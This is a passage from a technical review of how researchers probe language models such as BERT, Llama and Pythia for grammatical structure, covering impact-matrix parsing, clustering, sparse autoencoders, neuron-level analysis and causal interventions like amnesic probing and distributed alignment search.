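Without "rattle", BERT loses its best evidence that the missing noun is plural and names something that can make a noise, so this distance should be large. Repeating the procedure for all 30 ordered pairs of words in the sentence fills an impact matrix. An algorithm devised by Jason Eisner then searches the trees whose links do not cross for the one in which heads have the greatest total impact on their dependents. The algorithm also requires the root word, which Wu and colleagues took from the treebank. The method therefore uses one human label before any scoring begins, although they gave the baselines the same help.

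They tested the method on short sentences from the Penn Treebank and on Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD), a treebank with 1,000 English sentences. The scores are the percentage of words that received the right head.

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between activations | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, change in the probability of the hidden word | 52.7 | 34.1 |
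| Each word's head is the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word's head is the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Training makes a difference, since BERT with random weights does no better than the weakest baseline. But trained BERT's lead over the next-word chain is small. In the example sentence, the chain gets both determiners right, and the supplied root brings its score to three words out of six. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the relations BERT has learned seem to be mostly simple and local.

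BERT's lead on PUD grows when the scoring ignores which word in each link is the head, with 52.1% against 39.9%. Some of the disagreements about heads are reasonable. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method makes "on" the head of "Sunday", as some annotation schemes do. Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned a syntax of its own, without copying any human design.

### The pull of the main verb

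To see what this syntax would be like, Buder-Gröndahl repeated the experiment on PUD and compared the heads of 21,047 tokens in BERT's trees with their heads in the standard annotation, Universal Dependencies. The two differed for 58% of the tokens. In 35% of these cases, BERT's tree attached the word to the root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb.

The disagreements were much more common inside embedded clauses.

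| Word | Its head in the standard annotation | Different head in BERT's tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Root | 24 |
| Subject | Verb of a relative clause | 81 |
| Subject | Verb of a clause that serves as an object | 92 |
| Object | Root | 15 |
| Object | Verb of a relative clause | 78 |
| Object | Verb of a clause that serves as an object | 73 |

In "I don't know why I chose her", the standard annotation attaches "why" to "chose", because the sentence is about the reason for the choice. BERT's tree attaches it to "know". In "projects include extending the district", BERT's tree makes "district" depend on "include", although the district is what the projects extend. BERT's tree even splits simple noun phrases, attaching "new" to "put" instead of "limits" in "this will put new limits on".

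A preference for nearby words does not explain this pattern, because the average distance between a word and its head was slightly greater in BERT's trees (3.66 words) than in the standard ones (3.52).

A different theory of grammar explains only some of the unusual attachments in BERT's trees. In "browse at the morning market", BERT's tree attaches "market" to the preposition, as Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies does. In "there was a time", it attaches both "a" and "time" to "was". This doesn't match the analysis of many generative linguists, who treat "a" as the head of "a time", because "time" would then depend on "a". BERT's trees also sometimes attach the subject of an embedded clause to the main verb, which no mainstream theory does.

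Buder-Gröndahl's tentative explanation is that the main verb helps fill gaps almost anywhere in the sentence because it limits the grammar and meaning of many other words. Buder-Gröndahl ends the paper by questioning whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

### Strange grammar or poor measurement

The case for BERT having an alien grammar depends on how well the method would detect an ordinary one. *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this. It re-examines a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, which used the impact matrix to build phrase-structure trees. The algorithm splits the sentence in two where the average impact is large between words on the same side and small between words on opposite sides. It then splits each part in the same way until only single words remain.

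The natural baseline for English is a right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the next, and so on. Niu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random vectors and on numbers that encode the correct tree. The scores below combine the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases the method finds.

| Source of the tree | Short sentences | Sentences of all lengths |
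|---|---|---|
| BERT's impact matrix | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Right-branching baseline | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Same algorithm, random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Same algorithm, numbers that encode the correct tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |

BERT beats the baseline by only 1.3 and 2.3 points. Its trees are also closer to the right-branching trees (78.6 and 56.1 on the same measure) than to those in the treebank. The score for random vectors shows how much the algorithm contributes on its own.

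The last row is more damaging, because the algorithm scored only 67.0 and 50.1 even when given Roark-Hollingshead distances, which record how high in the tree each word joins the word before it. Niu and colleagues proved that these distances fully determine an unlabelled tree with two branches at every split. No such tree could score 100, because many phrases in the treebank have more than two parts. But since the algorithm scores poorly even with the correct distances, its poor scores with BERT are weak evidence about BERT. Niu and colleagues also tested the assumption that words in the same small phrase influence each other most. If so, impact should fall as Roark-Hollingshead distance rises, but the correlation was weakly positive, averaging between 0.15 and 0.30 within sentences.

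These results concern phrase-structure trees, but dependency trees built from impacts have a related problem. Impact measures every kind of influence, not only grammatical attachment. In the earlier example, "I don't know why I chose her", if "why" is hidden, the best clue that the gap contains a question word is "know", because "know" can introduce an indirect question. Linguists call this grammatical relation selection, but a dependency tree does not draw it as a link between "know" and "why". BERT could therefore treat "why" as part of the embedded clause and still produce a large impact from "know".

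The structural probe's results also count against an alien grammar. The probe recovered far more links than the impact matrix did from the same size of BERT, though on different sentences, so the impact matrix misses a good deal of ordinary structure. The probe may have found the standard tree because it was trained on labels for that tree. This objection would be stronger if BERT made the mistakes we would expect from its odd trees, such as matching the verb of an embedded clause to a noun in the main clause, but its near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement show little sign of them.

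The more likely explanation is therefore poor measurement. Buder-Gröndahl's study covers one model, one method and one English treebank. It shows only that measuring influence between words without labels is not enough to sort BERT's processing into the units of a familiar grammar.

### Clustering activations

Another approach is to look for categories of words instead of trees. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped activations by how close together they lie. Each activation starts in its own cluster. Each step then merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the spread within clusters, until 1,000 clusters remain. The same word can end up in different clusters if its activation differs between sentences.

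Three annotators then read 279 of the clusters from BERT's last layer, together with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Some clusters were finer than linguists' tags. For example, BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. One cluster combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", which presumably reflects the training text.

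Of the annotators' 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. In a separate comparison, Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a linguistic category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. By this standard, 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, rising to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes.

The study's design explains some of this. Comparing so many activations takes a lot of memory, so Dalvi and colleagues reduced about 5 million words to 210,000, partly by discarding function words such as "the" and "to" and any word that occurred more than ten times. They also annotated only the last layer, whereas syntax is usually easiest to decode from the middle layers. Even without these choices, distance between whole activations would reflect whatever varies most, which may well be the topic.

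The method's final step, in which people judge the clusters, also limits what it can discover. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as uninterpretable if nobody could say what its words had in common, though they acknowledged that BERT might have learned a relation that people cannot grasp. An unfamiliar grammatical category would probably be among the 36 clusters that the annotators rejected.

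### Sparse autoencoders

A more basic limitation of clustering is that it puts each activation into exactly one group. In the example sentence, "keys" is at once a noun, a plural, a subject and a word for small metal objects. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons are a poor place to look for separate properties like these, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

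A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths,

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where the matrix W and the vectors b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features,

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ,

where each vᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. The directions form a dictionary, which normally has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

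‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The procedure uses no labels.

For example, suppose b is zero, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 2, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty also distorts the strength slightly. With λ = 0.1, a strength of 1.95 gives a lower loss than the correct value of 2. Newer designs reduce this distortion by computing separately which features are present and how strong they are.

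The researcher still chooses λ and the dictionary size, and both affect the resulting features. A larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that made such maps of the same model reported different results. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score well on common summary measures, so a good score does not establish that the features come from what the network learned.

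Syntax poses a further difficulty because the autoencoder describes one activation at a time. It might find a feature for "plural" or "subject", but the dependence of "keys" on "rattle" is a relation between two words. A list of features for each word includes such a relation only if the network stores it at one of the two positions.

### Features shared across languages

Grammatical categories such as number and tense suit the method better. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Llama 3's training text was more than 90% English, while Aya 23 was designed for 23 languages.

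To find the grammatical features, they used treebanks to train a separate linear probe for each category in each of those 23 languages. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to each probe's output and kept the 32 most influential ones. For the same category, the overlap between languages was up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number found in any of the languages compared. For two languages, 50% means that they share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama 3 as in Aya 23, so it does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages.

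Removing the shared features from Llama 3's activations reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. This shows that the probes depended on a small set of multilingual features, but not whether the model's own behaviour depends on them.

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed features while Llama 3 was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. They raised a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value and checked whether the translation switched, for example, from present to past tense. A single feature was often enough, usually without changing the other grammatical categories they tested, though for some categories it often wasn't. The values also needed tuning for each category and language, and extreme ones sometimes produced nonsense. They also noticed that some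 features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

The study is good evidence that a network can learn abstract grammatical categories from mostly English text and reuse them for other languages. It is weaker evidence that researchers would find these same categories in the network without using labels. The autoencoder learned its dictionary without labels, but the researchers used treebank labels to choose which entries to examine, so they could not have found a feature for a category outside the treebanks' common scheme. As with the dimensions that multilingual BERT shares across languages, the overlap between languages does not require a universal grammar.

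Some of the shared features also encode more than one category. The features for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%, against an average of 13.9% for all pairs of categories. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words such as the French "il", which express both at once. Training on text puts no particular pressure on a network to separate two properties that usually occur together, even if grammar books treat them separately.

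### Single neurons again

Late in 2026, several groups challenged the assumption that had made autoencoders seem necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that certain neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do, which makes them candidates for building circuits. These neurons belong to the part of each transformer layer that processes one position at a time, after attention has brought in information from other positions.

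In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons look like arbitrary mixtures only because they grow by extending an existing role. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

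A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested related claims on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. AI agents also wrote descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

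*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron has a single effect on the output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

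The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new figure of about 70% for that model, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. The criteria and tools changed between the two, so the neurons themselves are not necessarily cleaner than before.

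A clear advantage of studying grammar through neurons is that they are part of the network, so the researcher does not have to choose a dictionary size or a penalty. But the examples that have drawn attention mostly concern names, topics and spellings. Distinguishing a neuron's most strongly activating passages from random text is also a much easier test than grammar requires, because a neuron that fires on plural subjects and one that fires on all plural nouns would respond to many of the same passages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues more generally that how readable neurons look depends on the texts used to examine them.

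### Choosing a name

The same problem arises for clusters, autoencoder features and neurons, because each needs a name before it can support a claim about grammar. Suppose a feature is active at "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet rattle". It might respond to words ending in "-s", to plural nouns or to plural subjects. Controlled sentences can distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher who looks only at the sentences where the feature is most active may see plural subjects everywhere and miss the simpler explanations.

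| Test word | Active if it detects "-s" | Active if it detects plural nouns | Active if it detects plural subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "children" in "The children sing" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "rattles" in "The key rattles" | Yes | No | No |
| "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets rattles" | Yes | Yes | No |

The candidate names still come from a person, or from a language model that learned to describe things from human writing. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that networks probably divide up the world differently from people, so a human explanation may predict a feature's activity poorly. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers had named "God". On closer inspection, it fired on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no obvious connection.

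A feature might also fit none of the columns in the table. It could be active for plural subjects of some verbs and singular subjects of others, which helps the network predict text but corresponds to no category in any grammar. Dismissing the feature as uninterpretable would miss the kind of discovery that label-free methods are meant to make. A researcher can study it without naming it, by changing its strength and recording which of the network's word predictions change.

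## Changing activations to test whether a grammatical code is used

When a language model reaches "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", a probe can often detect from the activation that the subject is plural. To test whether the network uses this information to predict the plural verb "rattle", a researcher can intervene by changing one or more activations at some layer and letting the later layers run on the changed values.

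Almost any damage to an activation affects the network's prediction, so an informative intervention needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction. Ideally, researchers also use grammar to predict which words should become more likely, and in which sentences.

### Erasing, flipping and copying

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions, and that the network encoded the subject's number along the direction a = (0.6, 0.8), with positive values for plural. If the activation at "cabinet" in the plural sentence is (1, 3), its coordinate along a is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is 1, which represents everything else the activation encodes. Suppose the activation in the singular version, "The key to the cabinet", is (2, −4), so its coordinates along the same two directions are −2 and −4. A researcher can then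 change the grammatical number encoded in the plural sentence's activation without changing the rest.

| Change | Number coordinate | Other coordinate | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | (1, 3) |
| Erase the number | 0 | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Flip the number | −3 | 1 | (−2.6, −1.8) |
| Copy the number from the singular version | −2 | 1 | (−2, −1) |

If the network uses this direction, erasing the number should make "rattle" and "rattles" about equally probable, while flipping or copying it should make "rattles" more probable than "rattle". Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the main difficulty is finding the right directions.

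### Erasure

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. It then removes each direction a that the classifier uses,

h′ = h − (a · h)a,

and trains a new classifier on what remains. The procedure repeats until a classifier can do no better than always guessing the commonest label.

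Erasing information about 12 broad parts of speech from BERT's last layer lowered its accuracy at filling in hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy dropped mainly on function words. For determiners such as "the", it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but for nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT filled in "rotate", "say" and "final" where the hidden words were "and", "of" and "a". This suggests that BERT uses the part of speech mainly to predict when a gap needs a function word.

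By contrast, erasing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer had almost no effect on word prediction, even though a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much erasure harmed word prediction. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer, since erasing them from some middle layers did more harm. Erasing information from one layer therefore tests only whether later layers use it.

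The size of these effects depends a lot on the erasure method. For the 41 types of dependency relation, the original procedure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and so removed most other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linearly available information about the labels while changing the activations as little as possible.

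The table shows BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to name, a setting in which it starts at 94.1%.

| Property and method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation, original study | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Dependency relation, original method repeated | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency relation, mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
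| Dependency relation, LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, original method repeated | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method on dependency relations, random removal lowered accuracy more than erasing the relations did, so the 87-point drop after erasure was no evidence that BERT uses them. The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, do provide such evidence, but the drop is only 7 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy rose above 96% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87.1% after the original method, which had evidently destroyed other information.

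Even when the erasure is clean, all these methods remove only information that a linear classifier can find, and Elazar and colleagues sometimes saw the property become easier to read again in later layers. Erasure also shows only that predictions get worse, which could happen even if the network used information about a clause in a way that no grammar describes.

### Moving a clause boundary

Flipping a property allows a more specific test. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) applied it to sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it has to agree with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of that clause, it should choose "are" to agree with "officers".

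Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one, to find how BERT encodes the boundary. They used only past-tense verbs such as "liked", which have the same form in the singular and plural, so that the classifiers would not learn agreement instead. The classifiers gave them eight directions in BERT's activation space. They then hid "is" or "are" in the test sentences and moved the activation at the gap along these directions, towards either "inside" or "outside" the clause.

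In BERT-base, the probability of choosing the wrong form was about 8% before the intervention. Pushing the activation towards "inside" raised it by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing it towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT originally got wrong, pushing the activation towards "outside" lowered this probability by up to 16 points. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as grammar predicts. Changes along random directions did not produce this pattern.

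These effects appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the boundary accurately in every layer. This is direct evidence that a probe can detect information in a layer even when the network does not use it there. The directions that Ravfogel and colleagues found with one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly. BERT's code for clause boundaries therefore seems to be partly general and partly specific to each type.

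### Flipping the subject's number

The effect of moving a clause boundary was real but modest. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, obtained a much larger one by editing number itself. They found up to eight perpendicular directions b₁ to b₈ that separate singular from plural subjects, and changed each activation h to

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ (h · bⱼ)bⱼ.

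Setting α to 1 erases the grammatical number, and setting α to 2 flips it. Hao and Linzen got the strongest results with α = 5.

Before the intervention, BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time. Applying this change at all positions in its eighth layer made it choose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the change merely destroyed information about number, because BERT would then have been right about half the time.

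The same study shows where BERT stores this information. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the number of the main subject. In layers up to the sixth, changing the activation at that word alone was enough to reverse the verb's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also reveals the subject's number. Changing the activation at "author" had no effect there, and neither did changing the activations at both words, so BERT must have spread the information to other positions as well. By the last layers, the information had moved to the gap where the main verb belongs.

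Grammatical number has only two values, so it is easy to flip. A single flip cannot rearrange a whole dependency tree, which is one reason other researchers edit structures that pair each word with a grammatical role.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention copies values from one run of the network into another. The simplest version, activation patching, replaces a whole activation. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" with the one from "The key to the cabinet". If the network's prediction switches from "rattle" to "rattles", something in that activation carries the subject's number. But the replacement also copies every other difference between the two activations.

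Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, copies only part of an activation. It rotates the activations so that the property lies along certain coordinates, swaps those coordinates, and rotates back:

b′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rb + P₁Rs).

Here b and s are the activations from the base and source sentences, and R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the coordinates for the property and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the opposite.

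In the earlier example, the base is "The keys to the cabinet", with b = (1, 3), and the source is "The key to the cabinet", with s = (2, −4). The calculation has three steps:

1. Rotating gives Rb = (3, 1) and Rs = (−2, −4), where the first coordinate is number.
2. Swapping the first coordinate gives (−2, 1).
3. Rotating back gives b′ = (−2, −1).

When the property occupies a single direction a, the whole operation reduces to

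b′ = b + (a · s − a · b)a,

which is (1, 3) + (−2 − 3)(0.6, 0.8) = (−2, −1), as before. In the other direction, copying the plural value into the singular sentence gives coordinates of 3 and −4, or an activation of (5, 0), and the network should then prefer "rattle".

The researcher does not know R in advance. DAS starts from a simple hypothesized algorithm, here "store the number of the subject, then choose the verb form that matches it". It then adjusts R by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until swapping makes the network produce the verb that the algorithm would produce. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then looks for it in the network.

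Rotation matters because a network may spread one property over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to output "true" if two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched, and "false" if only one pair was matched. Using DAS, they found that the network aligned almost perfectly with an algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches, whereas a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%.

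A good alignment can still be misleading about what the network stores. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues took what seemed to be a BERT model's representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. A direction for "plural subject" could likewise turn out to combine simpler features, such as "plural noun" and "first noun in the sentence".

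### Transfer between filler-gap constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", but it comes earlier in the sentence and leaves the normal object position empty. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty position a gap. Relative clauses, many questions and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked" also link a filler to a gap. Most theories of grammar treat these constructions as sharing some underlying structure, even though they look different.

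Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models treat them alike in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven constructions, including:

- embedded questions ("I know who the man liked")
- direct questions ("Who did the man like?")
- relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked was…")
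- clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked")
- topicalisation ("Actually, the boy the man liked")

Boguraev and colleagues paired each sentence with one that had no gap. "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They used DAS to find one direction that switches the model's prediction between the full stop and "him". They trained it on all the constructions except one, then tested the direction on the one they had left out.

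Their score is the logarithm of how much the swap changes the odds,

log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_s)) × (p′(y_s) / p′(y_b)) ],

where y_b is the continuation that suits the base sentence, y_s is the one that suits the source, and p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the swap. For example, if "him" is ten times as likely as the full stop before the swap and a tenth as likely after it, the score is log 100, or about 4.6.

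Their regression coefficients for the smallest model imply the following average scores. "Animacy" is the difference between questions about people ("who") and questions about things ("what").

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction used in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
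| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the direction keeps about 94% of its effect in a construction it was not trained on, but at the filler it keeps only half. The model seems to start with a code fairly specific to the construction and convert it into a more general one by the time it has to predict a gap.

Most of the constructions have similar continuations, which could explain the transfer even if fillers played no role. To check this, Boguraev and colleagues applied the directions to two controls: subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, and the same continuations without any filler, as in "Yesterday the man ran" and "Yesterday the man liked him". In sentences with a single clause, transfer to both controls was significantly weaker at every position.

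These results support the view that the constructions share structure, but they don't distinguish between theories that agree they do. The more interesting results depart from the usual account. Animacy plays no part in most analyses of filler-gap dependencies, yet it limited transfer even within one construction. Frequency also affected transfer. In a sample of 16,622 web sentences, embedded questions occurred 308 times and clefts 20 times. Directions from common constructions tended to work in others, while rare constructions tended to respond to directions from others. The main exception was relative clauses, the most common construction, which transferred poorly to the others.

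A generative linguist could attribute these effects to performance. People are also more likely to reuse a structure when its words are repeated, and linguists do not usually conclude that the grammar's rules are specific to those words. For a network, however, there is no independent way to separate the grammar from the process that applies it. Boguraev and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a human-like rule with noise, or could be evidence that the categories are fuzzy in people as well.

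Distance also limited the transfer. A direction learned from sentences with one clause worked poorly in the middle of sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", but its effect recovered at the final verb. Under a purely modular account, the mechanism would work the same way in both clauses.

### A test with new words

Because DAS learns from examples, it could find a direction that works on the training sentences without capturing the grammar behind them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* tested DAS on sentences with different templates and entirely different vocabulary from the training sentences. On Pythia 1B, its directions generalised poorly. Activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on both sets.

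The failure weakens the case for the particular directions that DAS finds, but the broader conclusion still holds. The same study used activation patching and found that the seven filler-gap constructions depend on a small, shared set of attention heads. In Pythia 1B, three heads in the middle layers were especially important for carrying information from the filler to the verb. They also stood out in 20 natural sentences from the web. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models had a similar arrangement.

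The study then strengthened the output of those three heads and ran the BLiMP minimal pairs again. Multiplying the output by up to 1.5 generally improved accuracy on filler-gap sentences, including ones with gaps in positions the original analysis had not covered. Accuracy also rose noticeably in other categories, including islands, binding and quantifiers. For subject-verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with a distracting noun before the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet rattle". These heads may therefore help track hierarchical structure in general. That would be evidence against a dedicated filler-gap mechanism in the network, though compatible with theories in which questions are built from more general operations.

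Activation patching gave quite different results for negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "No student has ever complained" is fine, but "The student has ever complained" is not. Conditionals, questions and "only" can also provide a suitable context. In an influential 1979 account, William Ladusaw proposed that these contexts all allow inferences from the general to the specific, as when "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Later linguists found exceptions, including questions.

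The important heads and layers varied across eight such contexts, and the study found no common mechanism. This fits the view that polarity items depend on several different conditions, but it is only weak evidence against a single condition. Activation patching shows which components matter but not what they encode, so different heads could be writing the same information into the activations.

### Islands that block a gap by degrees

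Islands, the structures that block questions such as "What will Selim sell and his bike?", have been a central example in arguments for universal grammar. But English speakers accept some sentences that violate island constraints. For example, "I know what she looked down and saw" has a gap in only one half of a coordinated phrase, which the standard constraint forbids.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied 33 phrases of this kind for which Fergus and colleagues had collected human ratings. To measure how strongly a model expects a gap, they compared its surprisal S at two continuations, "it" and the full stop, after "what" and after "that":

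[S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)].

The measure is high when "what" makes an object surprising and an empty object position expected. Across 25 models with up to 9 billion parameters, its correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

| "I know what she…" | Human rating (1 to 7) | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 4.90 |
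| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 1.34 |

Boguraev and Mahowald then used DAS on GPT-2 and two other small models. They found directions that control gaps in ordinary embedded questions, such as "I saw what she got", and applied them to the coordinated phrases. These directions had more effect in phrases where the model more readily accepted a gap. In the phrases that people reject, the ordinary filler-gap mechanism seems to be present but partly blocked.

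To find what blocks it, they trained DAS to copy a value from acceptable phrases into unacceptable ones, so that the model would expect a gap after "I saw what she baked cookies and won". As a control, they trained a second set of directions on the same sentences with the labels reversed, and subtracted its effect. The resulting directions worked on phrases outside the training set. Phrases of intermediate acceptability also tended to fall between the extremes, although the training had used only clear cases. That makes it less likely that DAS merely found a way to separate two lists of sentences.

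In the last experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald tried to find the meaning of one of these directions, at the word "and" in GPT-2. They measured where 100,000 short passages from old books fell along it. Passages such as "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end, and passages such as "meat and bread" near the unacceptable end. They propose that "and" has two senses, one that links stages of a single event and permits a gap, and another that only adds items together and does not permit one.

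The linguist John Ross, who discovered the constraint in 1967, had suggested something similar. He derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy", which would mean that the first phrase only looks like coordination. Ross's distinction was categorical, whereas the models' behaviour suggests one of degree. It would be useful to test this hypothesis in experiments on people, but nobody has done so yet.

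However, the direction might simply track whether the first verb has an object, and Boguraev and Mahowald say they cannot exclude this. In the acceptable phrases, the first verb tends to have no object, as in "looked down", while most unacceptable ones have an object, as in "baked cookies". A basic classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase could sort all 16 training phrases correctly. The passages from books do not settle the matter, because "meat and bread" joins nouns, unlike any of the test phrases.

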